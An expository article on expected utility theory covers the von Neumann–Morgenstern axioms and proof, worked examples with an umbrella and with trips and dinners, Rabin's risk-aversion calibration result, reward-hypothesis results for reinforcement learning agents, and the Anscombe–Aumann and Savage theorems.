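# Consistent Preferences over Gambles and the Utility Model of an Agent

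## What a utility function says about an agent

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Expected utility theory adds a rule for choosing when the outcome is uncertain, which is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add the products for each option, and take the option with the highest total. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists use the theory to model how people choose, philosophers discuss it as an account of rational choice, and computer scientists use it to design programs that plan.

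A utility function can describe an agent's preferences only if they are consistent in particular ways. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified these requirements in a theorem with four conditions on preferences between gambles.

### Ranking sure outcomes

A walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The walker would most like to stay dry with both hands free, then to stay dry while carrying an umbrella, and would least like to get wet. Assume for now that the walker knows the weather in advance. A utility function then only has to put these three outcomes in the right order, as the following two do.

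| | Wet | Dry, with umbrella | Dry, hands free |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Second function | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Under both functions, leaving the umbrella at home is better if the walker knows the day will be dry, and carrying it is better if the walker knows it will rain. Choices made when the outcomes are certain therefore cannot show which column of numbers is right. The numbers 2, 3 and 3.5 would fit those choices equally well.

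Economists call a function of this kind ordinal because only the order of its numbers is meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares it to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which talc scores 1 and topaz 8. Topaz scores higher because it scratches talc, but this does not mean that topaz is eight times as hard.

Now suppose there is an even chance of rain. Carrying the umbrella guarantees the middle outcome, while leaving it gives an even chance of the best or the worst. Leaving it has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 under both functions. Carrying it has a utility of 1 under the first function and 9 under the second. The walker should therefore leave the umbrella under the first function and take it under the second, even though both functions rank the three outcomes in the same order.

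The same reversal occurs without extreme numbers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chance of rain is 60%. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, by 5 to 4. With utilities of 2, 4 and 8, leaving it does, by 4.4 to 4.

Preferences between gambles show how far up the middle outcome lies between the worst and the best, which a ranking of sure outcomes does not. A walker described by the first function would risk a soaking if the chance of dry weather were better than one in ten, whereas a walker described by the second would want a chance better than nine in ten. A function that captures this difference is cardinal, because the relative sizes of the gaps between its numbers matter as well as their order.

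On the strict reading, those gaps, including the one between 1 and 10, describe which risks the walker will take, not amounts of enjoyment. They don't show that the first walker enjoys free hands nine times as much as the umbrella's shelter. According to *Expected utility* (2002), the statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and the economist Kenneth Arrow had already called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". The same work quotes Wakker's complaint that game theorists also treat the function as a unit of exchange between players, a use he thought disputable.

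### Outcomes, gambles and preferences

In expected utility theory, an outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. Gustafsson gives this definition in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of the theory. So if the walker minds getting wet through carelessness more than getting wet through bad luck, those are two different outcomes.

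Gustafsson points out a danger in this. Someone who may split outcomes as finely as they please can explain away any apparent inconsistency, and then the conditions rule out nothing. He proposes treating two outcomes as distinct only where an agent could rationally care about the difference. That brings a judgement about rationality into the description of the problem, before anyone has stated the conditions.

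A gamble, also called a lottery or prospect, is a probability distribution over outcomes, with the probabilities given. A sure outcome is a gamble in which one outcome has probability 1. For gambles X and Z and a probability p, the mixture pX + (1−p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The usual treatment equates a gamble over gambles with the one-stage gamble that has the same final probabilities, so a 50% chance of a 50% chance of a prize is the same as a 25% chance of it. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) calls this assumption "no fun in gambling". If an agent enjoys the suspense of a second draw, the description of its outcomes must include that suspense.

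The remaining notation concerns preference. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y; this is weak preference. X ≻ Y, strict preference, means that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. X ∼ Y, indifference, means that both hold. And if u is a utility function, the expected utility of a gamble X is

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o that X might yield and p(o) is the probability X gives to each.

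### The four conditions

Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two gambles, so for all X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Someone who prefers neither an apple nor an orange to the other, but isn't indifferent between them, has a preferential gap and violates completeness. Slightly improving one option can distinguish this gap from indifference. Adding a penny to the apple makes an indifferent agent prefer the apple, but an agent with a preferential gap may still be unable to rank the two.

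How demanding completeness is depends on what a preference is. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, any agent that must choose satisfies completeness automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) observes. If they are judgements that one thing is better than another, an agent can easily have no judgement about how two options compare. Most philosophers and decision theorists understand preferences in this second way.

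Transitivity is the condition that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Gustafsson's example of a violation is a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who cares only about taste. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so is indifferent within each pair. But the drinker can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Transitivity would require the drinker to find one lump at least as good as three.

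Continuity concerns three options in strict order. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

In words, the agent prefers a mixture of the best and worst options to the middle option, Y, if the best is likely enough, and prefers Y if the worst is likely enough. An agent violates this condition if it prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. Many textbooks instead define continuity as the existence of a probability at which the agent is exactly indifferent between the mixture and Y. Given the other three conditions, the two versions are equivalent.

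Independence is the condition that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. For all X, Y and Z, and any p strictly between 0 and 1,

X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z.

Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each gamble, so the agent's preference has reversed, which violates independence.

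The theorem needs the "if and only if" in the independence axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states independence in only one direction, from the plain gambles to the mixtures, which is too weak. Suppose an agent wants some chance of a prize but does not care how large the chance is. It is indifferent between a one-in-a-thousand chance and the prize itself, and only having no chance is worse. Its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and they never violate the one-way version of independence. Yet no utility function fits them, because the average utility would have to rise with the chance of the prize. The two-way version excludes this agent. Mixing the prize and nothing each half and half with the prize gives the prize for sure and a half chance of it. The agent is indifferent between these mixtures, so two-way independence would require it to be indifferent between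 the prize and nothing, which it is not.

### The theorem

Let there be finitely many outcomes, and let the agent's preferences range over all the gambles on them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is then as follows. The agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all gambles X and Y,

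X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

If an agent prefers gambles with higher expected values of a utility function u, then any other function v whose expected value ranks gambles the same way has the form v = a × u + b, where a and b are constants and a is greater than zero.

This result is a representation theorem, and its proof mostly consists of building the function from the agent's choices. An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as though it were maximising the function's average value, whatever goes on inside it. If an agent violates any of the conditions, no such function exists.

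By the last clause of the theorem, an agent's preferences determine its utility function except for the choice of a and b, which set the size of the unit and the zero point, much like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. So 0, 1 and 10 describe the same walker as 32, 33.8 and 50. They do not describe the same walker as 0, 9 and 10, because keeping both ends fixed forces a to be 1 and b to be 0, which leaves the middle number unchanged. The theorem also gives no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's. Two people may have identical preferences over every gamble on three holiday destinations, even though one loves the best destination and the other finds it only the least bad.

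The theorem also doesn't limit what an agent may want. Outcomes can include other people's welfare, so the agent need not be selfish. It need not be neutral about monetary risk either. Poole and Mackworth describe an agent that prefers $300,000 to an even chance of $1 million or nothing, but prefers the gamble to $275,000. The gamble pays $500,000 on average, but the agent's preferences are still consistent. Its utility rises steeply over the first few hundred thousand dollars and then flattens out.

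### From Bernoulli to Savage

The idea of averaging something other than money is much older than the theorem. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli argued that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, and that a pauper could not, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Bernoulli started from the worth of money and derived the choice from it. In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed the reverse, measuring how strongly a person wants things by the gambles that person would accept, though he gave no full proof that this could work. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and added the proof in the second edition of 1947. Their gambles have known probabilities, as in a casino. Savage dropped that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and derived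 both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

On the view of utility that follows Ramsey, an agent's preferences come first and the utility function summarizes them. It is therefore misleading to explain a preference by saying that the preferred option has higher utility.

### Whether agents do, must or will meet the conditions

A theorem stating that preferences meet certain conditions if and only if a utility function represents them does not show whether any agent has such preferences. Three questions about whether agents do are easy to confuse.

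Whether real agents meet the conditions is a question for experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, much of the work on whether expected utility theory fits people's behaviour tests conditions of this kind directly. Some results challenge something all four conditions assume, that people have preferences over outcomes. Poole and Mackworth recount an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same certain option as one in which 400 people die, only 22% chose it. The outcomes had not changed, so those answers cannot be preferences over outcomes.

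People's failure to meet the conditions does not settle whether rational agents must meet them, just as common mistakes in arithmetic do not settle what 17 times 24 is. But how people choose is easily confused with how they ought to choose. Hausman (2023) observes that many of economists' generalisations about how people choose are also claims about how people ought rationally to choose. Summaries of the theorem can blur the same distinction. In *VNM Theorem*, a reference page on the web forum LessWrong, abramdemski summarises the theorem as "rational decision making is best-average-case decision making". That follows only if rational agents have to meet the four conditions, which the theorem assumes and does not show.

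Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires all four conditions. Gustafsson argues that it does, mostly by means of money pumps, which are sequences of trades in which an agent's own preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. He concedes that for continuity he has only something close to a money-pump argument. Many others reject completeness because they think rationality constrains the judgements an agent has but does not require it to have one about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if an agent meets all four conditions, and so can be represented by a utility function, it may not really have one, since other representations, on which it is not maximising expected utility, may fit the same preferences.

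The third question is whether capable artificial agents will meet the conditions. AI textbooks can make this prediction look easier to justify than it is, because they build the conditions into the definition of "rational". Poole and Mackworth define an agent as rational if it obeys six axioms, which amount to the four conditions with some technical details made explicit. LaValle's *Planning Algorithms* does much the same in a passage headed *Axioms of rationality*, and explains completeness as "You must be able to make up your mind." Such a definition is acceptable, and Poole and Mackworth tell readers to decide for themselves whether it matches their intuitive notion of rationality. But under this definition, "a capable machine will be rational" is a substantive claim about how the machine's preferences fit together, and it needs a separate argument.

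Poole and Mackworth do not offer one, and for their purposes they do not need to. They accept that prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's rival account, predicts human decisions better, but reply that this does not make it the best theory for an artificial agent. They then assume utility theory as the basis for their agents' decisions. A designer can make that choice, but it leaves open what to expect of a machine whose designers never wrote down a utility function.

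## Three prizes: building a utility scale from choices

Suppose an agent can end up with a trip, a dinner or nothing. It prefers the trip to the dinner and the dinner to nothing. As with the walker's umbrella, only gambles can show where the dinner falls between the other two.

We assign the trip a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0. The agent then chooses between the dinner for certain and a gamble that yields the trip with probability p and otherwise nothing. It takes the gamble at p = 0.9 and the dinner at p = 0.2. If it is indifferent at p = 0.6, the dinner's utility is 0.6.

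That one number is enough to predict choices the agent has never faced. Let one option be a 45% chance of the trip, with an expected utility of 0.45. Let the other be a 10% chance of the trip, a 60% chance of the dinner and a 30% chance of nothing, with an expected utility of

0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.46.

The agent should choose the three-way gamble, but by a small margin. If it had been indifferent at 0.55 instead of 0.6, the total would have been 0.43 and the prediction would have reversed.

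The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent that meets the four conditions must choose in line with this arithmetic. This holds even though the agent has only said which of two things it likes better and may never have multiplied anything by a probability.

### From the example to the proof

Completeness and transitivity let the agent rank any finite number of prizes, so there is a best prize, b, and a worst, w. If preferences were cyclic, there might be no best prize from which to start the construction. An agent that is indifferent between b and w is indifferent between all gambles, and any constant function represents its preferences, so we assume that b ≻ w. We write [p] for the gamble that yields b with probability p and w otherwise.

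A higher chance of the best prize has to be better. This sounds too obvious to need a proof, but it depends on independence. Compare a 60% chance of the trip with a 45% chance. The 60% chance is better than nothing, because independence carries the agent's preference for the trip over nothing into a mixture in which the other 40% is nothing either way. Now mix each of these two, the 60% chance and nothing, with the 60% chance itself, in the proportion of one quarter to three quarters. One mixture is still a 60% chance of the trip, and the other is a 45% chance. By independence, the 60% chance is better. In general, for p > q,

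[p] = (1 − q/p)[p] + (q/p)[p] ≻ (1 − q/p)w + (q/p)[p] = [q].

Dean's lecture proofs, *Risk and Uncertainty*, give this argument in a few lines. Without independence, an agent might prefer an 80% chance of the trip to the trip itself. Two different chances of the trip could then be exactly as good as the dinner, so the dinner would have no single place on the scale.

By continuity, there is a chance of the trip at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the dinner. By the previous step, if the agent prefers some chance of the trip to the dinner, it also prefers every higher chance. So there is a threshold, t, above which the gamble is better than the dinner and below which it is not. If [t] itself were better than the dinner, then by continuity some mixture of [t] and nothing would be better too. But that mixture gives a chance of the trip below t, which contradicts the definition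 of t. If the dinner were better than [t], then some mixture of the trip and [t] would be worse than the dinner, although it gives a chance of the trip above t, which is also a contradiction. So by completeness the agent is indifferent between [t] and the dinner. Because higher chances are strictly better, t is the only such probability, and it is the dinner's utility, u.

Without continuity, there may be no probability at which the agent is indifferent between the dinner and a chance of the trip, just as an agent might refuse any chance of death, however small, for a candy bar. Without completeness, there may be a range of probabilities at which the agent prefers neither option. It might prefer the dinner to a 50% chance of the trip and a 70% chance of the trip to the dinner, but have no preference at the probabilities in between.

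The next step replaces the dinner inside a larger gamble. The three-way gamble is a mixture of 60% dinner and 40% a second gamble, which yields the trip a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The agent is indifferent between the dinner and [0.6], so independence makes it indifferent between the three-way gamble and the same mixture with [0.6] in the dinner's place. With more prizes, one repeats the replacement for each prize between the best and the worst. Transitivity then makes the agent indifferent between the original gamble and the final one.

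The result is a gamble over gambles, which reduces to a single gamble if we treat gambles as distributions over outcomes. The agent gets the trip 10% of the time directly and 60% × 60% = 36% of the time through the substitute, for a total of 46%. An agent that cared whether the uncertainty was resolved in one draw or two could accept every earlier step and still not consider the two-stage gamble equivalent to a single draw with a 46% chance of the trip.

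Every gamble X is therefore exactly as good as [U(X)], where U(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o). Since higher chances of b are better, X ≽ Y if and only if U(X) ≥ U(Y). This proves one direction of the theorem. For the other direction, suppose preferences rank gambles by their average utility. Averages are numbers, so these preferences are complete and transitive. Mixing a third gamble into two others multiplies both averages by the same positive factor and adds the same amount to each, which gives independence. If one number lies between two others, some weighted average of the outer two is above it and another is below it, which gives continuity.

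### What is left without independence

An agent that violates independence can still have a function that ranks every gamble, but that function can't simply average the scores of the prizes. Suppose an agent gives getting nothing a score of 0, the dinner 0.6 and the trip 1, and values a gamble at its average score minus the variance of the score, because it dislikes spread. A chance p of the trip is then worth p − p(1 − p) = p². The dinner for certain has no variance and is worth 0.6, so the agent is indifferent between it and about a 77.5% chance of the trip.

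A utility scale built from that answer would put the dinner at 0.775 and the three-way gamble at 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.775 = 0.565, which predicts that the agent prefers a 58% chance of the trip. The agent actually values the 58% chance at 0.336 and the three-way gamble at 0.356, so it chooses the three-way gamble. Its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and a function describes them, but no assignment of numbers to the three prizes predicts its choices by averaging.

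### Checking the proof by machine

The proof is short enough to follow by hand, and Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) also verified it by computer in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones. They introduce the assumptions in layers, which shows that the result about higher chances needs an ordering and independence, and that continuity is not needed until the indifference point.

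*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) did the same in Lean 4, another such program. Li splits independence into two claims, that mixing preserves strict preference and that it preserves indifference. If preferences are complete, the two claims together are equivalent to the two-way condition.

Li's version of continuity has a flaw, however. It covers three options ordered from best to worst but allows ties, so the middle option can be the best option itself. The condition then requires some mixture of the best and the worst to be better than the best, which independence forbids. An agent that meets all of Li's conditions as stated therefore cannot strictly prefer any option to another. A proof checker would not catch this, because it checks only that the theorem follows from its assumptions. Requiring the three options to be in strict order fixes the flaw.

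The argument depends on little about gambles beyond the rules for mixing them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) notes that Herstein and Milnor extended the theorem in 1953 from gambles on finitely many outcomes to "mixture spaces". A mixture space is any collection of things that can be blended in proportions obeying those rules.

### Why the scale is unique, and what that forbids

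The same construction proves the theorem's last clause, that only the unit and the zero point are free. Let v be any other function whose average ranks the gambles correctly. Each prize o is exactly as good as a gamble that yields b with probability u(o) and otherwise w, so v must give the two the same value:

v(o) = u(o) × v(b) + (1 − u(o)) × v(w) = (v(b) − v(w)) × u(o) + v(w).

This has the form a × u(o) + c, where c = v(w) and a = v(b) − v(w), which is positive because b is better than w. If somebody sets getting nothing at 20 and the trip at 70, the dinner has to be at 50.

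On that scale the dinner's number is five sevenths of the trip's, whereas on the original scale it was three fifths. So "the dinner is worth 60% of the trip" is true only of the original numbers and isn't a fact about the agent. But on every scale, the step from nothing to the dinner is 60% of the step from nothing to the trip. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) makes the general point that a utility such as 4.3 has meaning only through the preferences it represents.

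The free choice of unit and zero point is also why the theorem cannot be used to compare two agents' utilities. Suppose a second agent is indifferent between the dinner and a 30% chance of the trip. On scales from 0 to 1, the dinner has a utility of 0.6 for the first agent and 0.3 for the second. But the second agent's choices fit a scale of 0, 3 and 10 just as well, and on that scale its utility for the dinner is five times the first agent's. These numbers therefore cannot settle which agent should get a single dinner. Adding the two agents' utilities has the same problem, because the total depends on units that neither agent's preferences determine. Such comparisons need a further premise, for instance that the difference between the worst and best prizes matters equally to everyone.

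### Risk aversion as curvature

When outcomes are amounts of money, a risk-averse agent would rather receive a gamble's average payoff for certain than take the gamble. In expected utility theory, such an agent's utility curve must flatten as wealth rises, as in Bernoulli's case of the rich man and the pauper, because the theory can represent attitudes to risk only through the curve's shape. An agent that values each dollar equally but dislikes spread, like the variance-averse agent above, is not an expected utility maximiser with those values.

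This implies that people should be almost neutral toward risk in small bets, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. A person with $100,000 whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, a common assumption, would accept an even chance of losing $100 or winning $100.11. They would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 only if their entire wealth were below $1,100. Yet many people with much more than that would refuse the bet.

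Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that no other concave curve solves the problem. Suppose a risk-averse person maximises the expected utility of wealth and, at every level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. That person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money, however large.

The proof uses only the refusals and the fact that each dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Let r be the utility the person would lose with $100. Because they refuse the bet now, the first $110 they gain adds at most r. They would also refuse it if they were $110 richer, so the second $110 adds no more than the last $100 of the first $110. That $100 adds at most 10/11 of r. By the same argument, the limit for each further $110 is 10/11 of the previous limit. The limits sum to r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)²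 + …) = 11r, so no prize, however large, adds more than 11r.

By similar reasoning, losing $100 lowers utility by at least a tenth more when the person is $200 poorer. The first $200 of loss therefore lowers utility by at least 2r, the next $200 by at least 2.2r, and so on. After five such steps, the person has lost $1,000 and at least 12.2r of utility, which is more than any gain can offset.

Rabin shows that refusing the bet over a limited range of wealth is enough to produce strange results. Suppose we know only that a person never becomes risk-loving and refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 at every level of wealth up to $10,000 above what they have now. They must then refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Nobody has watched one person refuse the bet at every level of wealth, and a billionaire might well accept it, but this objection works only for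 people whose reluctance disappears as soon as they are slightly richer.

Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarises a different reply by Cox and Sadiraj, who argued that the theorem is a problem for expected utility of wealth but not of income. If outcomes are gains and losses from the person's current position, refusing the small bet at every level of wealth is a single fact about the utility curve near zero, and refusing the large bet does not follow from it. The four conditions permit this because they do not specify how to describe an outcome.

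But on this reply, someone who ends up with $100,000 after a win and someone who ends up with $100,000 after a loss are in different outcomes, and the theory no longer links a person's choices at one level of wealth to their choices at another. Gustafsson worried about this freedom in describing outcomes. Rabin himself suspected that people refuse small bets because of loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Loss aversion also depends on measuring outcomes from a starting point, and whether a theory that measures them this way still counts as expected utility theory depends partly on how broadly one uses the name.

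Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to general theories that don't average utilities, so the calibration theorem isn't a case for giving up independence either. The difficulty seems to come at least partly from measuring outcomes as total wealth, which most of these theories also do. The calibration theorem doesn't contradict the representation theorem, but it does count against a model that combines the four conditions with the assumption that only wealth matters.

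### Agents that collect rewards over time

The trip and the dinner are one-time prizes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, an agent instead receives a numerical reward after each step and tries to make the total large. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected sum of such rewards captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true.

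They take an outcome to be a history, meaning a finite sequence of the agent's observations and actions, and a goal to be a preference relation over gambles on histories. If the relation meets the four conditions, the theorem gives each history a utility. The reward for each step can then be defined trivially as the change in utility that the step makes. But that reward may depend on the whole history, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Designers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

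For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Let tA be the history A with a step t placed in front of it. The idea is that putting t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, whichever two histories they are:

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns each side into an average, so one can state the condition purely as an indifference between gambles. Suppose t is a year's wait and γ(t) is ½. The agent must then be indifferent between these two gambles:

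- a two-thirds chance of the trip after a year and a one-third chance of the dinner now;
- a two-thirds chance of the dinner after a year and a one-third chance of the trip now.

The rewards follow almost at once. Give the empty history, in which nothing has happened, a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. Setting B to the empty history in the equation above gives

u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A).

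A history's utility is thus its first reward plus the discounted utility of the rest, and applying this at each step gives a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet the five conditions if and only if such a reward and discount exist. They also show that the reward is unique except for its unit. Its zero point can't be chosen freely here, because adding 1 to every reward would make longer histories more attractive.

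Many ordinary goals fail the fifth condition. Someone who doesn't want the same dinner two nights in a row prefers Italian food after Thai and Thai after Italian, and no fixed rewards for the two dinners can produce that. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that some tasks have no Markov reward, and gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a task has one and build it if so. Such failures are often easy to repair. If the agent's latest observation includes what it ate yesterday, a Markov reward can express a preference for variety.

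Other goals conflict with the original four conditions, and extra memory doesn't remove the conflict. Engineers often tell a system to maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another at or above a limit. Suppose plan A scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, plan B scores 2 and −1, and average safety must not fall below 0. Then A is better, because B is not allowed. But an equal mixture of either plan with plan C, which scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety, is allowed. The mixture containing B is faster, so the preference reverses and independence fails. Bowling and colleagues give an example of this kind and another in which continuity fails.

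They also discuss an agent that wants a high total reward with little variance. It first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it chooses the number it didn't get, so the total is always 1. They attribute this case to the fifth condition and fix it by letting the agent remember the first number. This fix covers the agent's best course of action but not its whole ranking of gambles, because a penalty on variance also violates independence, as the agent with the 77.5% indifference point showed.

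The theorem also depends on how one extends preferences over histories to courses of action that may never end. Bowling and colleagues count one course as at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the histories it has produced so far are always at least as good as the other's. Abel and Ho describe this as one natural choice among several, and think the possible links between rewards and preferences remain largely unexplored.

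Later work has changed the conditions one at a time. Shakerinava and colleagues drop continuity and get rewards that are lists of numbers, where later entries only break ties in earlier ones. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth condition to a single fixed discount, for goals that depend on the whole distribution of total reward, not only its average.

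*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to randomness in the environment. Many learning algorithms give an agent an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading its choices over several actions. With the bonus, the agent would rather toss a coin between two equally good actions than take either one directly. Independence forbids this preference if the coin toss counts as a gamble. Under the paper's restriction it doesn't count, so the bonus is compatible with expected utility theory.

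## A horse race: deriving probabilities as well as utilities

The gambles so far have had stated probabilities, like those of a fair roulette wheel, but most choices do not. Someone betting on a horse race, or deciding whether a pain is worth a visit to the doctor, has to judge how likely each result is, and sensible people may disagree. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not apply until someone supplies the probabilities.

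In 1963 the statistician Frank Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann showed how to derive an agent's probabilities from its preferences by comparing bets on the race with spins of a wheel. Take the agent from the last section, for which the trip has a utility of 1, the dinner 0.6 and nothing 0. It chooses between a bet that yields the trip if horse 1 wins and a spin that yields the trip with probability q. If it is indifferent at q = 0.3, its probability for horse 1 is 0.3. This is the method that placed the dinner between the trip and nothing, with a bet on the horse now in the dinner's place.

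Suppose there are three horses, and the agent's probabilities for them are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. An act assigns an outcome, or a gamble, to each state of the world, and here the states are the possible winners. The act that yields the trip if horse 1 wins, the dinner if horse 2 wins and nothing if horse 3 wins has an expected utility of

0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6.

So the agent should be indifferent between this act and the dinner for certain, although nobody has told it any odds.

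### From gambles to acts

So far, numbers found in this way need not behave like probabilities, or even add up to 1. Anscombe and Aumann ensure that they do by placing conditions on preferences between acts. In HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach*, the first four are again completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, applied to acts instead of gambles. Acts are mixed state by state, so whichever horse wins, an equal mixture of f and g gives an even chance of what f yields or what g yields when that horse wins.

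Two further conditions are new. The agent must not be indifferent between all acts. And its preferences must be monotone: if, in every state, it likes the gamble that f yields there at least as much as the gamble that g yields there, it likes f at least as much as g. (To compare two gambles on their own, it compares acts that yield the same gamble whatever happens.)

Mixing state by state also assumes that the timing of the chance doesn't matter. A coin could be tossed before the race to decide which of two bets to place or, as in the mixed act, after the race to decide which bet's prize the agent receives. The theorem treats these as the same act, so it does not cover an agent that cares about the order.

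The case of two horses shows why the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a bet on horse 1 and a chance q₁ of the trip, and between a bet on horse 2 and a chance q₂. Suppose also that a fair coin toss decides which bet the agent gets. Whichever horse wins, the agent has a half chance of holding the winning bet, and so a half chance of the trip. By independence, we can replace each bet with its equivalent on the wheel, which gives a chance of ½q₁ + ½q₂. Since the agent prefers higher chances, this must equal ½, so q₁ + q₂ = 1. An agent with 0.3 for one horse and 0.5 for the other violates independence, as many people do in Ellsberg's urn problems.

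The general proof starts from Herstein and Milnor's result for mixture spaces. Acts form such a space, so there is a function V that ranks them and gives every mixture the average of its parts' values. Set V at 0 for the act that yields nothing in every state. Let f be any act and n the number of states, and consider a one-in-n chance of f with nothing otherwise. The same act results from picking one of the n states at random and then taking an act that yields f's gamble in that state and nothing in all the others. V must give both descriptions the same value, which is possible only if

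V(f) = V₁(f(1)) + V₂(f(2)) + … + Vₙ(f(n)),

where Vₛ(f(s)) is the value of receiving f(s) in state s and nothing elsewhere.

Each Vₛ averages over gambles, so it is an expected utility, but up to this point every state may have a utility function of its own. Monotonicity removes that freedom. It makes the agent rank gambles the same way in every state that matters to it, so by the uniqueness clause of the earlier theorem these functions differ only in unit and zero point. Since they all give nothing a value of 0, each Vₛ is a weight times a common utility function u. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities, and the agent ranks acts by

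Σ P(s) × EU(f(s)).

P is unique, and u is fixed as tightly as in the earlier theorem.

### Savage's theorem

Anscombe and Aumann still need the wheel, whose probabilities everyone accepts. Savage had done without one nine years earlier. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces his theory to two lines of work, which he combined. In the first, Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti derived probabilities from bets and argued that an agent whose odds break the rules of probability would accept bets that together guarantee a loss (a Dutch book). The second was von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

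Savage's agent has preferences over acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. An event is a set of states, such as "horse 1 or horse 3 wins". His first postulate is that the preferences are complete and transitive, and his second is the sure-thing principle.

Let f and g be acts that yield the same outcomes as each other whenever an event E does not occur. Replace those shared outcomes with any others, again the same for both acts, and leave what each act yields in E unchanged. Call the new acts f\* and g\*. Then

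f ≽ g if and only if f\* ≽ g\*.

| | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | trip | nothing | nothing |
| g | nothing | trip | nothing |
| f\* | trip | nothing | trip |
| g\* | nothing | trip | trip |

Here E is the event that horse 1 or horse 2 wins. If horse 3 wins, f and g both yield nothing, while f\* and g\* both yield the trip. An agent that prefers f to g must also prefer f\* to g\*. The principle resembles independence, except that the shared outcome depends on an event rather than a stated chance.

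Savage illustrated the postulate with a businessman who is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. The story is persuasive partly because it assumes that he has a preference "given a Republican win" that does not depend on what he would get after a Democratic one, which is what the postulate is needed to guarantee.

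The other postulates are as follows.

- Replacing an outcome with a better one, on any event that the agent does not treat as impossible, makes an act better. Which outcomes are better is the same in every event.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- If f is better than g, then for any outcome, however good or bad, one can divide the states into finitely many events so small that switching either act to that outcome on any one of them does not reverse the preference.

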